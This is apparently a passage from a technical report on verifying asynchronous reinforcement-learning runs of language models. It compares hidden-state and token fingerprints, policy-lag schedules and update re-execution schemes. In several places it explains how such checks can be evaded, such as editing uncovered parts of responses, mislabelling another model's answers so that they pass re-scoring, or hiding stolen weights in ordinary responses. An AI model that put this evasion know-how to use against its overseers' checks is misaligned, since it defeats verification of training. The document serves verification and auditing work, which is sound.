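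Miahi and Belilovsky, who describe a later version of grail, write that the proof stops contributors from submitting rollouts from outdated checkpoints. The calculation does not support this claim, because an outdated checkpoint may be nearly identical to the current one. In their measurements, more than 98 per cent of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same over eight updates, the most grail's learner made between two published checkpoints. Only a test on neighbouring checkpoints could show whether their hidden states still differ enough for the proof to detect the outdated one.

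### Who wrote the text

Running version 5 over a text produces version 5's hidden states for that text, whoever wrote it. A matching fingerprint is therefore evidence that the right weights processed the tokens, but not that they generated them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) calls such a fingerprint a proof of "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity". The difference mattered in practice. Templar Research found that some contributors were altering parts of their responses that the sketches did not cover, and one symptom was that responses became much shorter.

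Validators can test the choice of tokens by re-scoring, which means computing the probability that the claimed version gives to each recorded token. A model usually picks tokens to which it gives a high probability, and text from another source tends to contain more tokens that the claimed version would almost never have picked. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore looked for a second cluster of probabilities near zero. Templar Research tried several statistics and found the 10th percentile the most reliable, with the median helping in harder cases. For example, if a tenth of the tokens in honest responses usually have a probability below 0.3, but a tenth of those in a new response have a probability below 0.02, the validator has reason to suspect the new response. Templar Research calculated these statistics for the whole response and again for its beginning, where a small change could otherwise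 go unnoticed.

Because unusual prompts can also produce low probabilities, Templar Research treated one bad result as a warning and banned a contributor only if a large share of their sampled rollouts failed. The policy did not generate the text that tools return, and may assign it a very low probability, so the verifier would have to leave those tokens out of the calculation and use other evidence to confirm that the tool returned them.

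These statistics leave a lot of freedom, because many different responses can have normal probabilities. Karvonen and colleagues also show that a model with altered weights can be adjusted to give the expected average. Their own method, Token-DiFR, removes most of this freedom by using the random seed. Common generation software chooses the token with the highest total

z_i = ℓ_i + T · g_i,

where ℓ_i is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature (a setting for how random the choice is), and g_i is a random number that depends on the seed. Suppose T is 1, two tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.5, and the seed gives them the random numbers 0.3 and 1.1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so the model picks the second token. A verifier on other hardware might compute scores of 2.01 and 1.49, but with the same seed it would still pick the second. If the record contained the first token instead,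 it would fall short of the verifier's choice by 0.28. Token-DiFR averages these shortfalls over many tokens.

Seeds are useful even if the generation software is not fully deterministic. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its highest-scoring token, and produced 80 different responses. Token-DiFR avoids this problem by running the recorded text through the model and checking each token given the recorded tokens before it, so one mismatch does not affect the next check. In honest runs, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched.

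In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, Token-DiFR needed about 300 tokens to detect weights compressed to four bits, and thousands to detect smaller changes. A fingerprint based on hidden states needed two tokens to detect the same compression, because hidden states carry more information than the chosen token. Combining the methods would test both the weights and the choice of tokens.

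When the actor and the verifier used different GPUs, the hidden-state fingerprint needed about 26 times as much data to detect a slightly compressed cache in the 30-billion-parameter model with the same accuracy. For that model, one legitimate software package also deviated from the reference about as much as the compressed cache did. A verifier would therefore do best to use the developer's exact hardware and software, and would need to decide beforehand which differences to accept.

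### When the trainer is the suspect

In both INTELLECT-2 and grail-v0, the validators trusted the learner. It published the weights, and they compared each fingerprint with those weights. A successful check meant that the actor had used the weights it received but did not test the update claim, so a dishonest developer could generate rollouts that passed the check and train on something else.

Hidden-state fingerprints are weaker evidence against a developer than against a contributor. Karvonen and colleagues argue that someone who serves a cheaper model must still run the right one to make valid fingerprints, and so loses the saving. This deters a contributor who wants to save money. But a developer who wants to hide where a text came from already has the right weights, and running them once over the text takes little compute compared with training. A verifier with the archived weights and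 the text can compute the hidden states anyway, so a fingerprint mainly adds a date. If the developer committed to it early, someone had run those weights over that text by then.

Token choices are harder to fake if the developer can't choose the seed. When the seed and weights are fixed in advance, almost any text from another source would contain many tokens that sampling with them would not have produced.

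Rinberg and colleagues study a closer case, in which a company's own server may be compromised. An intruder who controls it might smuggle out the model's weights by hiding data in ordinary responses. In their design, a different server logs every prompt, response and seed, along with the exact version of the model and the code. An isolated third server re-scores a random selection. For a 30-billion-parameter model, they estimate that this would limit the hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic, so a theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200. The estimate is a useful measure of how little freedom a seed leaves to whoever controls the generation.

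However, the design assumes that nobody can alter the log unnoticed, that the suspect can't predict or influence which responses are checked, and that the checking server is honest. A company can meet these conditions when the suspect is an intruder in one of its servers, but when the suspect is the developer training the model, it controls the log, the selection and the checking server. The verifier would have to make the random selection, run the checking server and obtain a log the developer can't rewrite. Obtaining that log may be the hardest part, because responses to customers have to leave the developer's data centre, while training rollouts can stay inside it.

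The verifier also needs access to the weights. *VeriLLM* (2025) uses commitments and random sampling to let any participant audit a response without a trusted coordinator, at an overhead of about 1 per cent. This approach suits an open model, but a developer with secret weights would probably agree to checks only in a facility that both it and the verifier trust.

### Responses from several versions

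The checks in INTELLECT-2 and grail-v0 compared each response with one set of weights. If the weights change during a response, the verifier has to check each segment against the weights that generated it.

The amount of work for the verifier depends on whether the actor recomputed its cache when the weights changed. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which a rollout may span two consecutive versions and the actors recompute the cache after each change of weights. If actor B in the earlier timeline had recomputed its cache this way, the verifier would run version 5 over the first 300 tokens, version 6 over the first 900 and version 7 over all 1,200, each time checking only the tokens that version generated. It would process 2,400 tokens instead of 1,200. With eight segments of equal length, the work would be 4.5 times that of a single pass. If the actor had kept its old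 cache, the verifier would process each token only once, switching versions where the actor did.

The fingerprints would also need to change. TOPLOC covers 32 tokens at a time, and actor B's weights first change after token 300, inside the block from 289 to 320. A fingerprint of that block would mix hidden states from two versions of the weights. The actor could avoid this by ending the block at token 300 and starting a new one.

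Grail's 16 positions could all miss a short segment. If the validator picks them at random, the chance that none falls in actor B's first 300 tokens is only 1 per cent, but for a segment of 60 tokens it is 44 per cent. The verifier should therefore choose some positions from every segment. The seed needs less adjustment because Rinberg and colleagues calculate each token's random number from the seed and the token's position. The sequence of random numbers could therefore continue unchanged when new weights arrive.

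Short segments remain a problem for any test that relies on token choices. In a segment of 20 tokens, only two fall in the lowest tenth, which is too few to judge whether the probabilities are normal. A verifier could combine segments from many responses that name the same version. This would test whether that version's declared output is genuine as a whole, but a few false segments could still go unnoticed.

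## The case for limiting policy lag in advance

Developers choose whether a batch can mix several policy versions. Before training, they could fix a schedule that states which version may generate each batch. The verifier could then work out the source version from the step number, as in a synchronous run, and the actors and the learner could still work at the same time. Some training systems already follow such a schedule or limit the lag, but their developers wanted stable learning and simple coordination. The added benefit to a verifier is an inference.

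### Fixed lag and maximum lag

A maximum lag corresponds to the bounded-lag claim. If the maximum is 4 updates, a rollout used to update version 1,000 may come from any of the five versions from 996 to 1,000. If the lag is fixed at 4 updates, the rollout must come from version 996. A developer could describe either rule as "a lag of four", but the verifier has to do a different amount of work for each.

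With a fixed lag, the verifier loads one set of weights and re-scores the whole batch. If the rule sets only a maximum lag, the developer must record in the transcript which version generated each rollout. A dishonest developer could then insert text from another source and attribute it to whichever of the five allowed versions makes it look most plausible. If that text had a 5 per cent chance of passing the test under each version, and the five tests were independent, it would have a 23 per cent chance of passing at least one. Neighbouring versions give similar probabilities, so the real advantage would be smaller.

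A maximum lag also allows the weights to change during a response. If a response has 1,200 tokens and the actor only moves forward through the five versions, there are about 87 billion ways to divide the tokens among them, compared with one under a fixed lag.

A limit shortens the list of versions the verifier has to consider, but neither rule proves where a rollout came from, so the verifier still has to test whether one of those versions generated the text.

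### The six-minute windows of grail-v0

The clearest example of a fixed schedule is the series of windows in Templar Research's grail-v0. The table shows three consecutive windows. Each checkpoint has the same number as the window that ended when the learner published it.

| Window | Actors generate with | Validators check | Learner trains on | Learner publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Checkpoint 9 | Rollouts from window 9 | Rollouts from window 9 | Checkpoint 10 |
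| 11 | Checkpoint 10 | Rollouts from window 10 | Rollouts from window 10 | Checkpoint 11 |
| 12 | Checkpoint 11 | Rollouts from window 11 | Rollouts from window 11 | Checkpoint 12 |

The rollouts from window 10 come from checkpoint 9. The learner starts window 11 with checkpoint 10 and uses these rollouts during that window, so the lag is one checkpoint. The lag in updates is larger and grows during the window. If the learner makes eight updates per window, the lag is 8 at the first update in window 11 and 15 at the last. A verifier who knows the number of updates per window can still calculate the source version of every batch.

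If the learner waited for the validators' results, it could not use the rollouts from window 10 until window 12, and the lag would grow to between 16 and 23 updates. Templar Research therefore let training start before validation was finished, and accepting the risk of one window with false rollouts did not destabilize learning in their experiments. This order would also suit a transcript, because an outside verifier who wants to detect false rollouts can do so after the update if the developer committed to the rollouts beforehand.

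Templar Research's description is not entirely consistent, since it also refers to the learner's data as "verified rollouts" and to the actors as working with "varying policy lag". "Verified" may mean that the contributors had passed earlier checks, and the varying lag may refer to the updates within a window, but we would need a transcript to confirm either reading.

A schedule like this also limits how long a response can take. At 50 tokens a second, an actor could write 18,000 tokens in a six-minute window, so it couldn't finish a response of 32,000 tokens. The developer could use longer windows, but then all the data would be older.

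### INTELLECT-2's step counter

INTELLECT-2 used a looser arrangement. Its actors regularly polled a central counter, which returned the earliest training step that did not yet have enough rollouts. This let contributors join and leave at any time. The counter determined which step a rollout was for, but not which weights the actor used.

Jaghouar and colleagues aimed for a lag of two steps because new weights took a long time to reach the actors. They write that the weights could come from "two or more" steps earlier, depending on how long the broadcast took. With eight updates per step, a lag of exactly two steps is 16 to 23 updates.

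The relay servers kept only the last five checkpoints, so an actor could download any of five versions, the same number that a maximum lag of four checkpoints would allow. But an actor that already had an older checkpoint could keep using it, and the system usually, but not always, rejected the resulting rollouts. A fixed schedule would have required, for example, every rollout for step 100 to come from the weights published after step 97. Contributors with slow connections would then have lost some working time.

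Unlike grail-v0, INTELLECT-2 validated rollouts before training on them. The validators checked only a random selection, so they usually finished within a minute. In the run with shorter responses, the learner took about 22 minutes per step, so this delay hardly mattered. In grail-v0, even a short delay would have held rollouts back by a whole window, because the learner collected new ones only at window boundaries.

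### What a limit costs in speed

The drawback of limiting policy lag depends on how much the limit slows asynchronous training. The best-known speed figure comes from AReaL, which was up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous training. Fu and colleagues compared it with a synchronous version of their own system and with verl, a widely used open-source framework, on the same number of GPUs.

| Model and task | Synchronous AReaL | verl | Asynchronous AReaL | Speed-up over each |
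|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, maths | 41.0 hours | 33.6 hours | 14.8 hours | 2.77 and 2.27 |
| 7 billion, maths | 57.7 | 52.1 | 25.4 | 2.27 and 2.05 |
| 14 billion, coding | 48.8 | 44.4 | 21.9 | 2.23 and 2.03 |
| 32 billion, coding | 51.1 | 46.4 | 31.1 | 1.64 and 1.49 |

The headline speedup comes from the smallest model, compared with the slower of the two baselines. The largest model trained about 50% faster than with verl, whose training hours are estimated from measured throughput. In three of the four cases, the asynchronous model scored within 0.2 percentage points of synchronous AReaL's model, and in the other it scored 1.4 points higher. The speedup may also be smaller when responses are short, because generation then can't keep up with the learner.

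These asynchronous runs already had a maximum lag, of 8 steps for maths and 4 for coding, so they are good evidence that a developer can limit lag and still train much faster than in a synchronous run. They are weaker evidence about a fixed lag, which would also prevent actors from changing weights during a response. In a separate test on four machines, allowing such changes increased generation throughput by 12 per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 17 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model. Preventing them would therefore reduce throughput by about 11 and 15 per cent respectively. Fu and colleagues also warn that a very tight maximum slows generation whenever a few responses are extremely long, and they recommend a generous one.

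A newer comparison by Li and colleagues suggests that developers can remove the oldest data without losing much speed. Their proposed filter, PACE, decides how many responses to reject based on the number waiting, and which ones based on their lag. On single-turn and multi-turn mathematical problems, it gave better validation results than unfiltered asynchronous training and kept most of the time that asynchronous training saves. But the number of rejections depends on how busy the system is, so a verifier could not predict it from the schedule and would need an account of the discarded responses.

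The drawback of a fixed lag is clearest when a few responses are very slow. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a typical response takes ten minutes, but a single slow one holds up its batch for two hours. Suppose one response in a hundred is this slow and the learner updates every ten minutes. Under a fixed schedule, the whole batch has to come from one policy version, so a batch that includes the slow response needs a lag of at least 12. The other 99 responses are ready after ten minutes but have to wait for the slow one. Under a maximum lag of 12, they go to the learner at once, and the average lag is about 1.1.

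The developer could instead keep the lag short and drop responses that miss the deadline. He, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* that filtering by completion time favours short responses. The model would then learn from a biased sample of its own responses, and training on the hardest problems would probably suffer most.

### How much lag learning tolerates

If old data harmed learning badly, developers would keep the lag short anyway, and a limit would barely constrain them. Experiments on how much old data harms learning have produced very different results.

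Fu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths under several maximum lags and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. The synchronous run scored 42.0 per cent. With ordinary PPO, the score fell to 40.0 per cent at a maximum lag of 2 steps and 35.7 per cent at 8. At a maximum lag of 4 it was 23.3 per cent, lower than with no limit, so something besides lag must have affected that run.

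They then changed the objective. Ordinary PPO clips the importance ratio itself, and with old data a token's ratio may be past the clipping point before the learner has even started on the batch. The decoupled objective uses a third policy, the learner's own at the start of the step, and clips only the change since then:

(π_prox / π_behav) · min[u·A, clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A], with u = π_θ / π_prox.

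Here π_behav is the behaviour policy, π_prox the policy at the start of the step, π_θ the current policy, A the advantage (how much better than expected the response was) and ε the clipping range. Suppose a token in a successful response had a probability of 0.20 under the behaviour policy, 0.30 at the start of the step and 0.33 now, and ε is 0.2. The ordinary ratio is 0.33/0.20 = 1.65, above the ceiling of 1.2, so the token does not contribute to the update. The decoupled objective applies clipping only to the ratio 0.33/0.30 = 1.1, which is within the range, so the token still contributes. With this objective, the model scored 41.0 per cent at a maximum lag of 8 steps, 38.7 per cent at 16 and 36.9 per cent without a limit.

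Before the main INTELLECT-2 run, Jaghouar and colleagues tested a lag of up to four steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on maths with GRPO and a context of 2,048 tokens. The reward rose as it did in a synchronous run, which is reassuring for small models with short responses. The main run used a 32-billion-parameter model, a context of 32,000 tokens and a lag of two steps, and had no synchronous run for comparison. Jaghouar and colleagues found larger models less stable in general, so the result of the small test may not hold for them.

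Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) got less reassuring results in *GAC*, where they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths with plain GRPO at different lags, measured in updates. The synchronous run was stable. At a lag of 8, training went well until about step 220, when reward and accuracy collapsed and did not recover. The collapse came at about step 150 with a lag of 16, and at about step 130 with a lag of 32.

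Before each collapse, successive updates began to point in similar directions, whereas in synchronous training they were almost at right angles. Xu and colleagues therefore propose Gradient Alignment Control (GAC), which compares each gradient with the previous one. If the two are too similar, GAC shrinks the part of the new gradient that lies along the old one, and if they are extremely similar, it skips the update. For example, if the previous gradient points along the first axis and the new one is (3, 4), GAC might change the new one to (1.5, 4). At a lag of 16, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with GAC averaged 53.7 per cent accuracy on seven maths benchmarks, compared with 48.0 for plain GRPO and 53.8 for synchronous training. Training with GAC remained stable at a lag of 32.

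The method would slightly complicate a transcript. A verifier would also need the previous gradient to re-execute an update, and a skipped update would leave two consecutive policy versions with the same hash.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both the learning rate and the lag in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. Their actors received new weights every S updates, so the lag rose from 0 to S − 1 and then returned to 0. They trained 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models on maths with plain GRPO. Both models gave the results in this table, which shows the number of updates before collapse.

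| Updates between new weights (S) | Learning rate 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on S multiplied by the learning rate. Runs were stable when the product was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more, so doubling S roughly halved the highest safe learning rate. How soon a run collapsed depended only on the learning rate. With S at 32 and slightly lower learning rates than those in the table, the 3-billion-parameter model stayed stable for about 1,400 updates.

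Song and colleagues could date a collapse only to a multiple of S updates, so the two models could appear to agree even if their collapse times differed somewhat. They ran most settings only once, although three random seeds gave the same collapse times for the larger Llama model at S = 32. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, tested only at S = 16, took twice as long to collapse at each of the three higher learning rates and was stable at the lowest.

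He and colleagues used much longer lags, of over a hundred updates. Their method, group-mass capping, computes one importance ratio for each response, the product of its token ratios, and caps the average of these ratios within a group. Suppose four responses to a prompt have ratios of 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 and 5.6, and the cap is 1.2. The average is 2.0, so the method multiplies all four ratios by 0.6. A simpler method, TIC-GRPO, removes the response with the ratio of 5.6 and so loses whatever the model could have learned from it.

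With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a fixed lag of 128 updates, group-mass capping scored 59.0 per cent on a maths benchmark, compared with 55.4 for TIC-GRPO and 35.3 for plain GRPO. Without lag, the three methods ended at about the same level. He and colleagues also simulated an asynchronous system in which longer responses had longer lags, averaging about 140 to 160 updates. In this simulation, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 59.6 per cent over six benchmarks with group-mass capping, 36.1 with plain GRPO and 35.6 with GAC. GAC's success at lags of 16 and 32 therefore did not extend to these conditions. However, He and colleagues ran GAC as a competitor to their own method, and other settings might have suited it better.

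### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring lag in different units. A maximum of 8 steps in AReaL is 32 to 35 updates, about the same as the longest lag in *GAC*. Jaghouar and colleagues also count in steps, so their lag of four could be several times as long as a lag of four updates. Experiments also differ in whether the stated lag applies to every rollout, as in the fixed-lag test of He and colleagues, or only to the oldest.

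The learning rate probably matters as much as the unit. A lag of 16 updates matters little if each update barely changes the policy. The convergence analysis of He and colleagues supports this independently of the experiments by Song and colleagues. The part of its upper bound on the remaining error that is due to lag grows with η⁴ times the average of τ⁴, where η is the learning rate and τ is the lag. For a constant lag this is (ητ)⁴, so halving the learning rate offsets doubling the lag, just as in the Llama runs.

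Because of the fourth power, a few very old rollouts can also matter more than all the others together. In the example with the two-hour response, the average of τ⁴ is about 20,700 under the fixed lag of 12 and about 210 under the maximum lag of 12. To make up for the difference, the developer would have to reduce the learning rate by a factor of about three. This calculation uses an upper bound, so it indicates the direction of the effect better than its size.

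A short experiment can also miss a collapse. Plain GRPO with a lag of 8 collapsed at step 220, so it would have looked stable in a test that stopped at step 200. Song and colleagues similarly warn that lowering the learning rate may only delay a collapse.

Finally, the algorithms differ. The main INTELLECT-2 run had an average lag of about 20 updates and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷. The product of the two is about four times as large as in one of the Llama runs that collapsed, yet INTELLECT-2's task rewards rose significantly. Jaghouar and colleagues used a different model and put extra limits on the ratios and gradients, so the boundary that Song and colleagues found for plain GRPO evidently does not apply to every system. A regulator could not take a safe lag from any of these papers and write it into a rule for all developers.

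### When better methods make long lags usable

Methods such as group-mass capping weaken one argument for a short lag. If developers can train models well on data that is 100 updates old, they have less reason of their own to keep the lag at four updates, and a rule requiring them to do so would increasingly work against their interests.

The conflict may be limited in practice, because long lags may add little speed. Xu and colleagues write that a lag of 16 updates gives most asynchronous systems all the throughput they can gain. They offer no measurements, but if they are right, many developers would lose little throughput under a maximum of about 16. Shorter lags also benefit developers by allowing a higher learning rate, according to Song and colleagues.

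Better methods also weaken the main objection to a fixed lag, which was that all the data would be as old as the slowest response. This matters less if the algorithm can use old data. A fixed lag of 64 helps a verifier more than a maximum lag of 4, because it permits only one version instead of five. However, a long fixed lag gives a dishonest developer time to generate many extra responses and choose among them. At ten minutes per update, a lag of 64 would leave nearly 11 hours between the publication of a version and the update that used its rollouts. The verifier could reduce this risk by requiring the hash of each rollout soon after the actor was due to finish it.

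A fixed schedule would suit pipelines whose responses take similar amounts of time and whose actors receive new weights quickly. Mathematics and short coding problems with a strict length limit are obvious examples. A system with a one-step overlap already has a fixed lag.

Long agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, would lose much more. INTELLECT-3 kept responses whose tokens came from up to eight policies, so a fixed schedule that allowed for the slowest of them would make every rollout about eight steps old. The developer could reduce the lag on shorter tasks by setting a different fixed lag for each kind of task before training, say 1 step for mathematics and 8 for software projects. The prompt would then determine the version, though any response that took longer than expected would still miss its deadline. The experiments above tested only mathematics and coding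 problems, and Xu and colleagues leave agentic tool use to future work. The evidence that learning tolerates lag is therefore weakest for long agentic tasks, which need the longest lags.

Large replay buffers are incompatible with a short limit on lag. In Ape-X, a maximum lag of 4 updates would cut the buffer from 2 million transitions to about 2,600, and a fixed lag would defeat the purpose of sampling old and new experience at random. In a league, the limit could apply only to the side that is learning, since the frozen opponents are old by design.

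## The case for checking only the learner

Version records, fingerprints and limits on policy lag are all meant to establish which policy generated the data. A verifier could instead check only the update claim. Once the developer has committed to a batch, the learner's new weights follow from that batch, the old weights and the optimizer state. A verifier who has all three can re-execute the update, even if the batch mixes rollouts from eight policy versions or comes from a buffer of old experience.

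No published work makes this case for reinforcement learning, so this section builds it from how update rules work and from recent schemes for checking training on fixed datasets.

### What the update rule uses

Some off-policy rules use the probabilities that the actors recorded. V-trace, the correction in IMPALA, divides by them, and Espeholt and colleagues allow the behaviour policy to be any policy at all. Their learner moves the policy in the direction

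ρ · A · ∇log π(a|x),

where ρ is the importance ratio with its ceiling and A is how much better than expected the action turned out. AReaL's decoupled objective also divides by the behaviour policy's probability. In the earlier example, a token had a probability of 0.20 when the actor generated it and 0.30 at the start of the learner's step. If the developer recorded 0.30 for both, the token's contribution to the update would fall by a third, and re-execution would not reveal the error.

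The learner in INTELLECT-2 instead computed its own probabilities, using the policy at the start of each step. Jaghouar and colleagues write that this makes asynchronous generation "transparent to the trainer", because the calculation is the same for fresh and old data. Suppose an actor gave a token a probability of 0.10, the policy at the start of the step gives it 0.20, and the current policy gives it 0.22. The learner uses a ratio of 0.22/0.20 = 1.1 and does not use the actor's 0.10. Each step consisted of eight updates, and the denominators for all eight came from the weights before the first. To re-execute the fifth update, a verifier therefore needs the weights just before it, plus either the probabilities the learner computed at the start of the step or the weights from four updates earlier, from which it can recompute them.

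One-step Q-learning needs no probabilities from anyone. The learner takes a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′, and moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum covers every action a′ available in the next state. Suppose the reward is 0, there is no discount, and the network values the two possible next actions at 0.5 and 0.9. The target is 0.9, even if the player who generated the data went on to choose the other action. The source of the data affects which situations the network learns about, but the formula has no place for it. Methods that add up the rewards of several steps, as Ape-X does, lose this property, because the later rewards depend on what the player did next.

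With any of these rules, the verifier has to run exactly the developer's version of the calculation. For example, ordinary GRPO sets no upper limit on the importance ratio of a token in a bad response. Jaghouar and colleagues found that very large ratios destabilized training, so they capped them at 4. If a verifier used the ordinary formula for a token with a ratio of 100, the token's contribution would be 25 times too large. The result can also depend on how the software is compiled. In their smaller trial runs, switching on an automatic compiler made training collapse in its later stages, probably because of one faulty routine.

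### Three schemes for checking updates

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) notes that forgers could build records that passed early proof-of-learning checks with fewer resources than honest training takes. Its scheme is for scientists who check each other's training runs. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) covers companies that pay an outside provider to fine-tune a model. Liu and Sharma's system, Witnesses, should let readers trust published results without repeating the training.

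| | Liu and Sharma | Su and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters | Qwen3-4B, BERT-large, ResNet-152 and Stable Diffusion | Three small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters |
| Training | Pre-training | Training on fixed datasets | Image and signal classification, image reconstruction |
| Who re-executes | Software on the trainer's machine, during the run | A committee, after the run | Another scientist |
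| What they compare | Fingerprints of the weights, and the optimizer state | Gradients at the end of an interval | Weights at the end of a segment |
| Cost | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory, checking 1% of updates | 14.3% more computation, checking 5% of intervals | 1.5 to 2.3 times one retraining, checking 10 segments |
| Tested on reinforcement learning | No | No | No |

### Witnesses

In Witnesses, the re-execution takes place on the trainer's own hardware while training continues. For each update, software running beside the learner follows these steps:

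1. It records fingerprints of the current weights and optimizer state, and a hash of the batch.
2. The learner makes the update, and the software records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. The software derives a random number from a hash of these entries. The number selects about one update in 100 for checking.
4. If it selects the update, the software restores the old state, runs the update again, and compares the results. It also records one randomly chosen weight from each result.

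The software signs every entry and links it to the previous one. The fingerprint of the weights before an update has to match the fingerprint after the previous update, so a developer can't train on an extra batch between two recorded updates without causing a mismatch. An outside verifier needs only an ordinary processor to check the finished chain.

To make a fingerprint, the software multiplies each row of weights by a set of fixed random directions and hashes the results. Liu and Sharma prove that, in exact arithmetic, if the fingerprint uses 10 directions, any change to a row that leaves the fingerprint the same must alter at least 11 weights. The proof alone gives little protection, because a weight chosen at random from 2 billion would almost never be one of those 11. So they also trained a model with 100 million parameters to change its behaviour while keeping its fingerprint the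 same, and the fingerprint still exposed every altered version they report.

The sampling rate is a larger weakness. If a verifier checks 1 per cent of updates, a single false update has a 99 per cent chance of going unchecked, and the verifier has a 95 per cent chance of catching the developer only if about 300 updates are false. Liu and Sharma tested data changes spread evenly over the run, which are easier to catch by sampling than a single swap of the weights.

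The scheme also depends on being able to trust the software beside the learner. Liu and Sharma hide its workings in an obfuscated program and assume that the trainer cannot copy, imitate or alter it. In a small test, they had an AI coding agent attack the program for eight hours without success, but they do not claim that the program is fully secure. This protection may be enough for a research leaderboard, but a company or government hiding a violation could have skilled engineers work on the program for months, on machines it fully controls. The formal version of the scheme uses cryptographic proofs instead, but Liu and Sharma used the obfuscated program in practice because it is faster.

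They write that the system works for any closed update function, meaning one whose only inputs are the weights, the optimizer state and the batch. They limit its size so that a trainer can't hide training data inside it. Off-policy rules could count as closed if the developer put all their other inputs into the batch, including the rewards and any recorded probabilities. For a rule like INTELLECT-2's, the batch would also need the probabilities from the start of the step, and a verifier would have to check separately that the learner had computed those correctly.

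### OVIG and SciCheck

In OVIG, the provider saves its state every s steps and, after training, publishes a hash that covers the saved states. A random draw then selects some of the intervals between these states, and each committee member re-executes the selected intervals on its own hardware.

The original proof-of-learning scheme allowed for numerical differences between machines by measuring the distance between the two sets of final weights. OVIG instead compares the gradients at those two sets of weights, computed on the same batch. If the weights differ by a small amount δ, the gradients differ by about Hδ, where H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A difference of 0.001 changes the gradient by 0.1 in a direction with a curvature of 100, but by only 0.001 in a direction with a curvature of 1. The distance between the weights is the same in both cases, although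 the first difference has a much greater effect on the loss.

To test the method, Su and colleagues let an attacker add a second gradient to each update, which pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as strongly as the check allowed. With intervals of 2,000 steps, the attack on Qwen3-4B always succeeded when the check measured the distance between weights, and never succeeded against OVIG. Even before Su and colleagues tripled the permitted differences as a safety margin, the committee would have wrongly rejected at most 0.43 per cent of honest steps.

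In another test, OVIG rejected every interval in which the provider reused a gradient from an earlier step. An honest asynchronous learner would not fail for this reason, because it computes a new gradient from old data.

Su and colleagues' estimate of 46 GiB of storage for a million steps comes from a favourable case, because they trained only 25 million of the model's 4 billion weights and used an optimizer that keeps no running averages. If the provider trained all the weights with Adam, each saved state would take about 48 GB, and the same 500 intervals would need about 24 TB.

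Reinforcement learning would require changes to OVIG. OVIG publishes the dataset and the order of the batches before training, but a reinforcement-learning developer could only commit to each batch as it arrived. The limits on gradient differences might also need regular adjustment. Su and colleagues set them during the first steps, when honest differences were largest, so the limits remained valid later. In reinforcement learning, however, Jaghouar and colleagues saw gradients grow steadily, especially in larger models. Neither team tested whether the numerical differences grow with the gradients, but if they do, a committee using limits from the first steps would later reject honest updates.

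OVIG also relies on an honest majority in the committee and on a deposit that the provider loses if any checked interval fails. In one example, a deposit of about $500 is enough to make cheating unprofitable. A developer hiding a rule violation would have more at stake than the cost of training, so the penalty would have to be much larger.

In SciCheck, the verifying scientist trains a reference model, uses its gradient statistics to judge whether the submitted run looks normal, and re-executes ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps each. The statistics were almost useless against runs in which the trainer had skipped some of the work and filled the gap with slightly altered copies of genuine statistics. Re-execution caught every run with half the training missing, but between 31 and 47 per cent of runs with a tenth missing passed both checks. By the sampling formula, re-executing ten segments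 should miss such a run about 35 per cent of the time, and the scientist would need to re-execute 29 segments to catch 95 per cent of them.

Only the second part seems suitable for reinforcement learning. A reference run would need its own actors, so for a run like INTELLECT-2 it would take about 5.5 times as much compute as the learner's work alone.

Nguyen and colleagues also point out that their protocol does not require the segments to join up, so a trainer could present segments from an honest run together with the final model from a different run. Witnesses and OVIG prevent this by linking each saved state to the next.

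### Correct updates from falsely labelled data

SciCheck rejected every run with poisoned labels because the verifier re-ran each segment on the declared dataset, which both sides had. OVIG's committee similarly checks the training data against a dataset published in advance. In reinforcement learning, nobody has an independent copy of the rollouts, so a batch of someone else's answers would pass re-execution, as in the multiplication example.

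The main objection to checking only the learner is that a developer could misrepresent where the training data came from. Off-policy rules make this objection more serious because they can use data from almost anywhere. With Q-learning, a developer could add recorded human games to the replay buffer and label them as the agent's own, and each entry would have the same four fields as a real one. With INTELLECT-2's rule, the developer could insert a larger model's answers or an old collection of solutions, and the learner would compute its own probabilities for them as usual.

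V-trace requires the behaviour policy's probabilities, but this doesn't stop a developer from passing off another model's answer as the learner's own. Suppose the learner is updating version 5, and the developer wants to use an answer from a larger model. The larger model gave one token a probability of 0.90, while version 5 gives it 0.02. If the developer records 0.90, the ratio of version 5's probability to the recorded one is about 0.02, so the token hardly affects the update. If the developer instead attributes the answer to version 5 and records 0.02, the ratio is 1 and the token counts 45 times as much, which makes the borrowed answer more useful for training. A verifier who loads version 5 and re-scores the token will also get 0.02, so the recorded probability will look correct. The only warning sign is that version 5 would rarely have chosen so many improbable tokens.

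Rewards raise the same problem, since the learner takes them from the batch. A verifier can recompute some of them. In INTELLECT-2, each prompt specified a target length, and every token above or below it reduced the reward by 0.0003. A correct answer that was 1,000 tokens too long earned 0.7 instead of 1. Anyone with the text and the reward checker could confirm this, which would show that the answer deserved its reward regardless of who wrote it.

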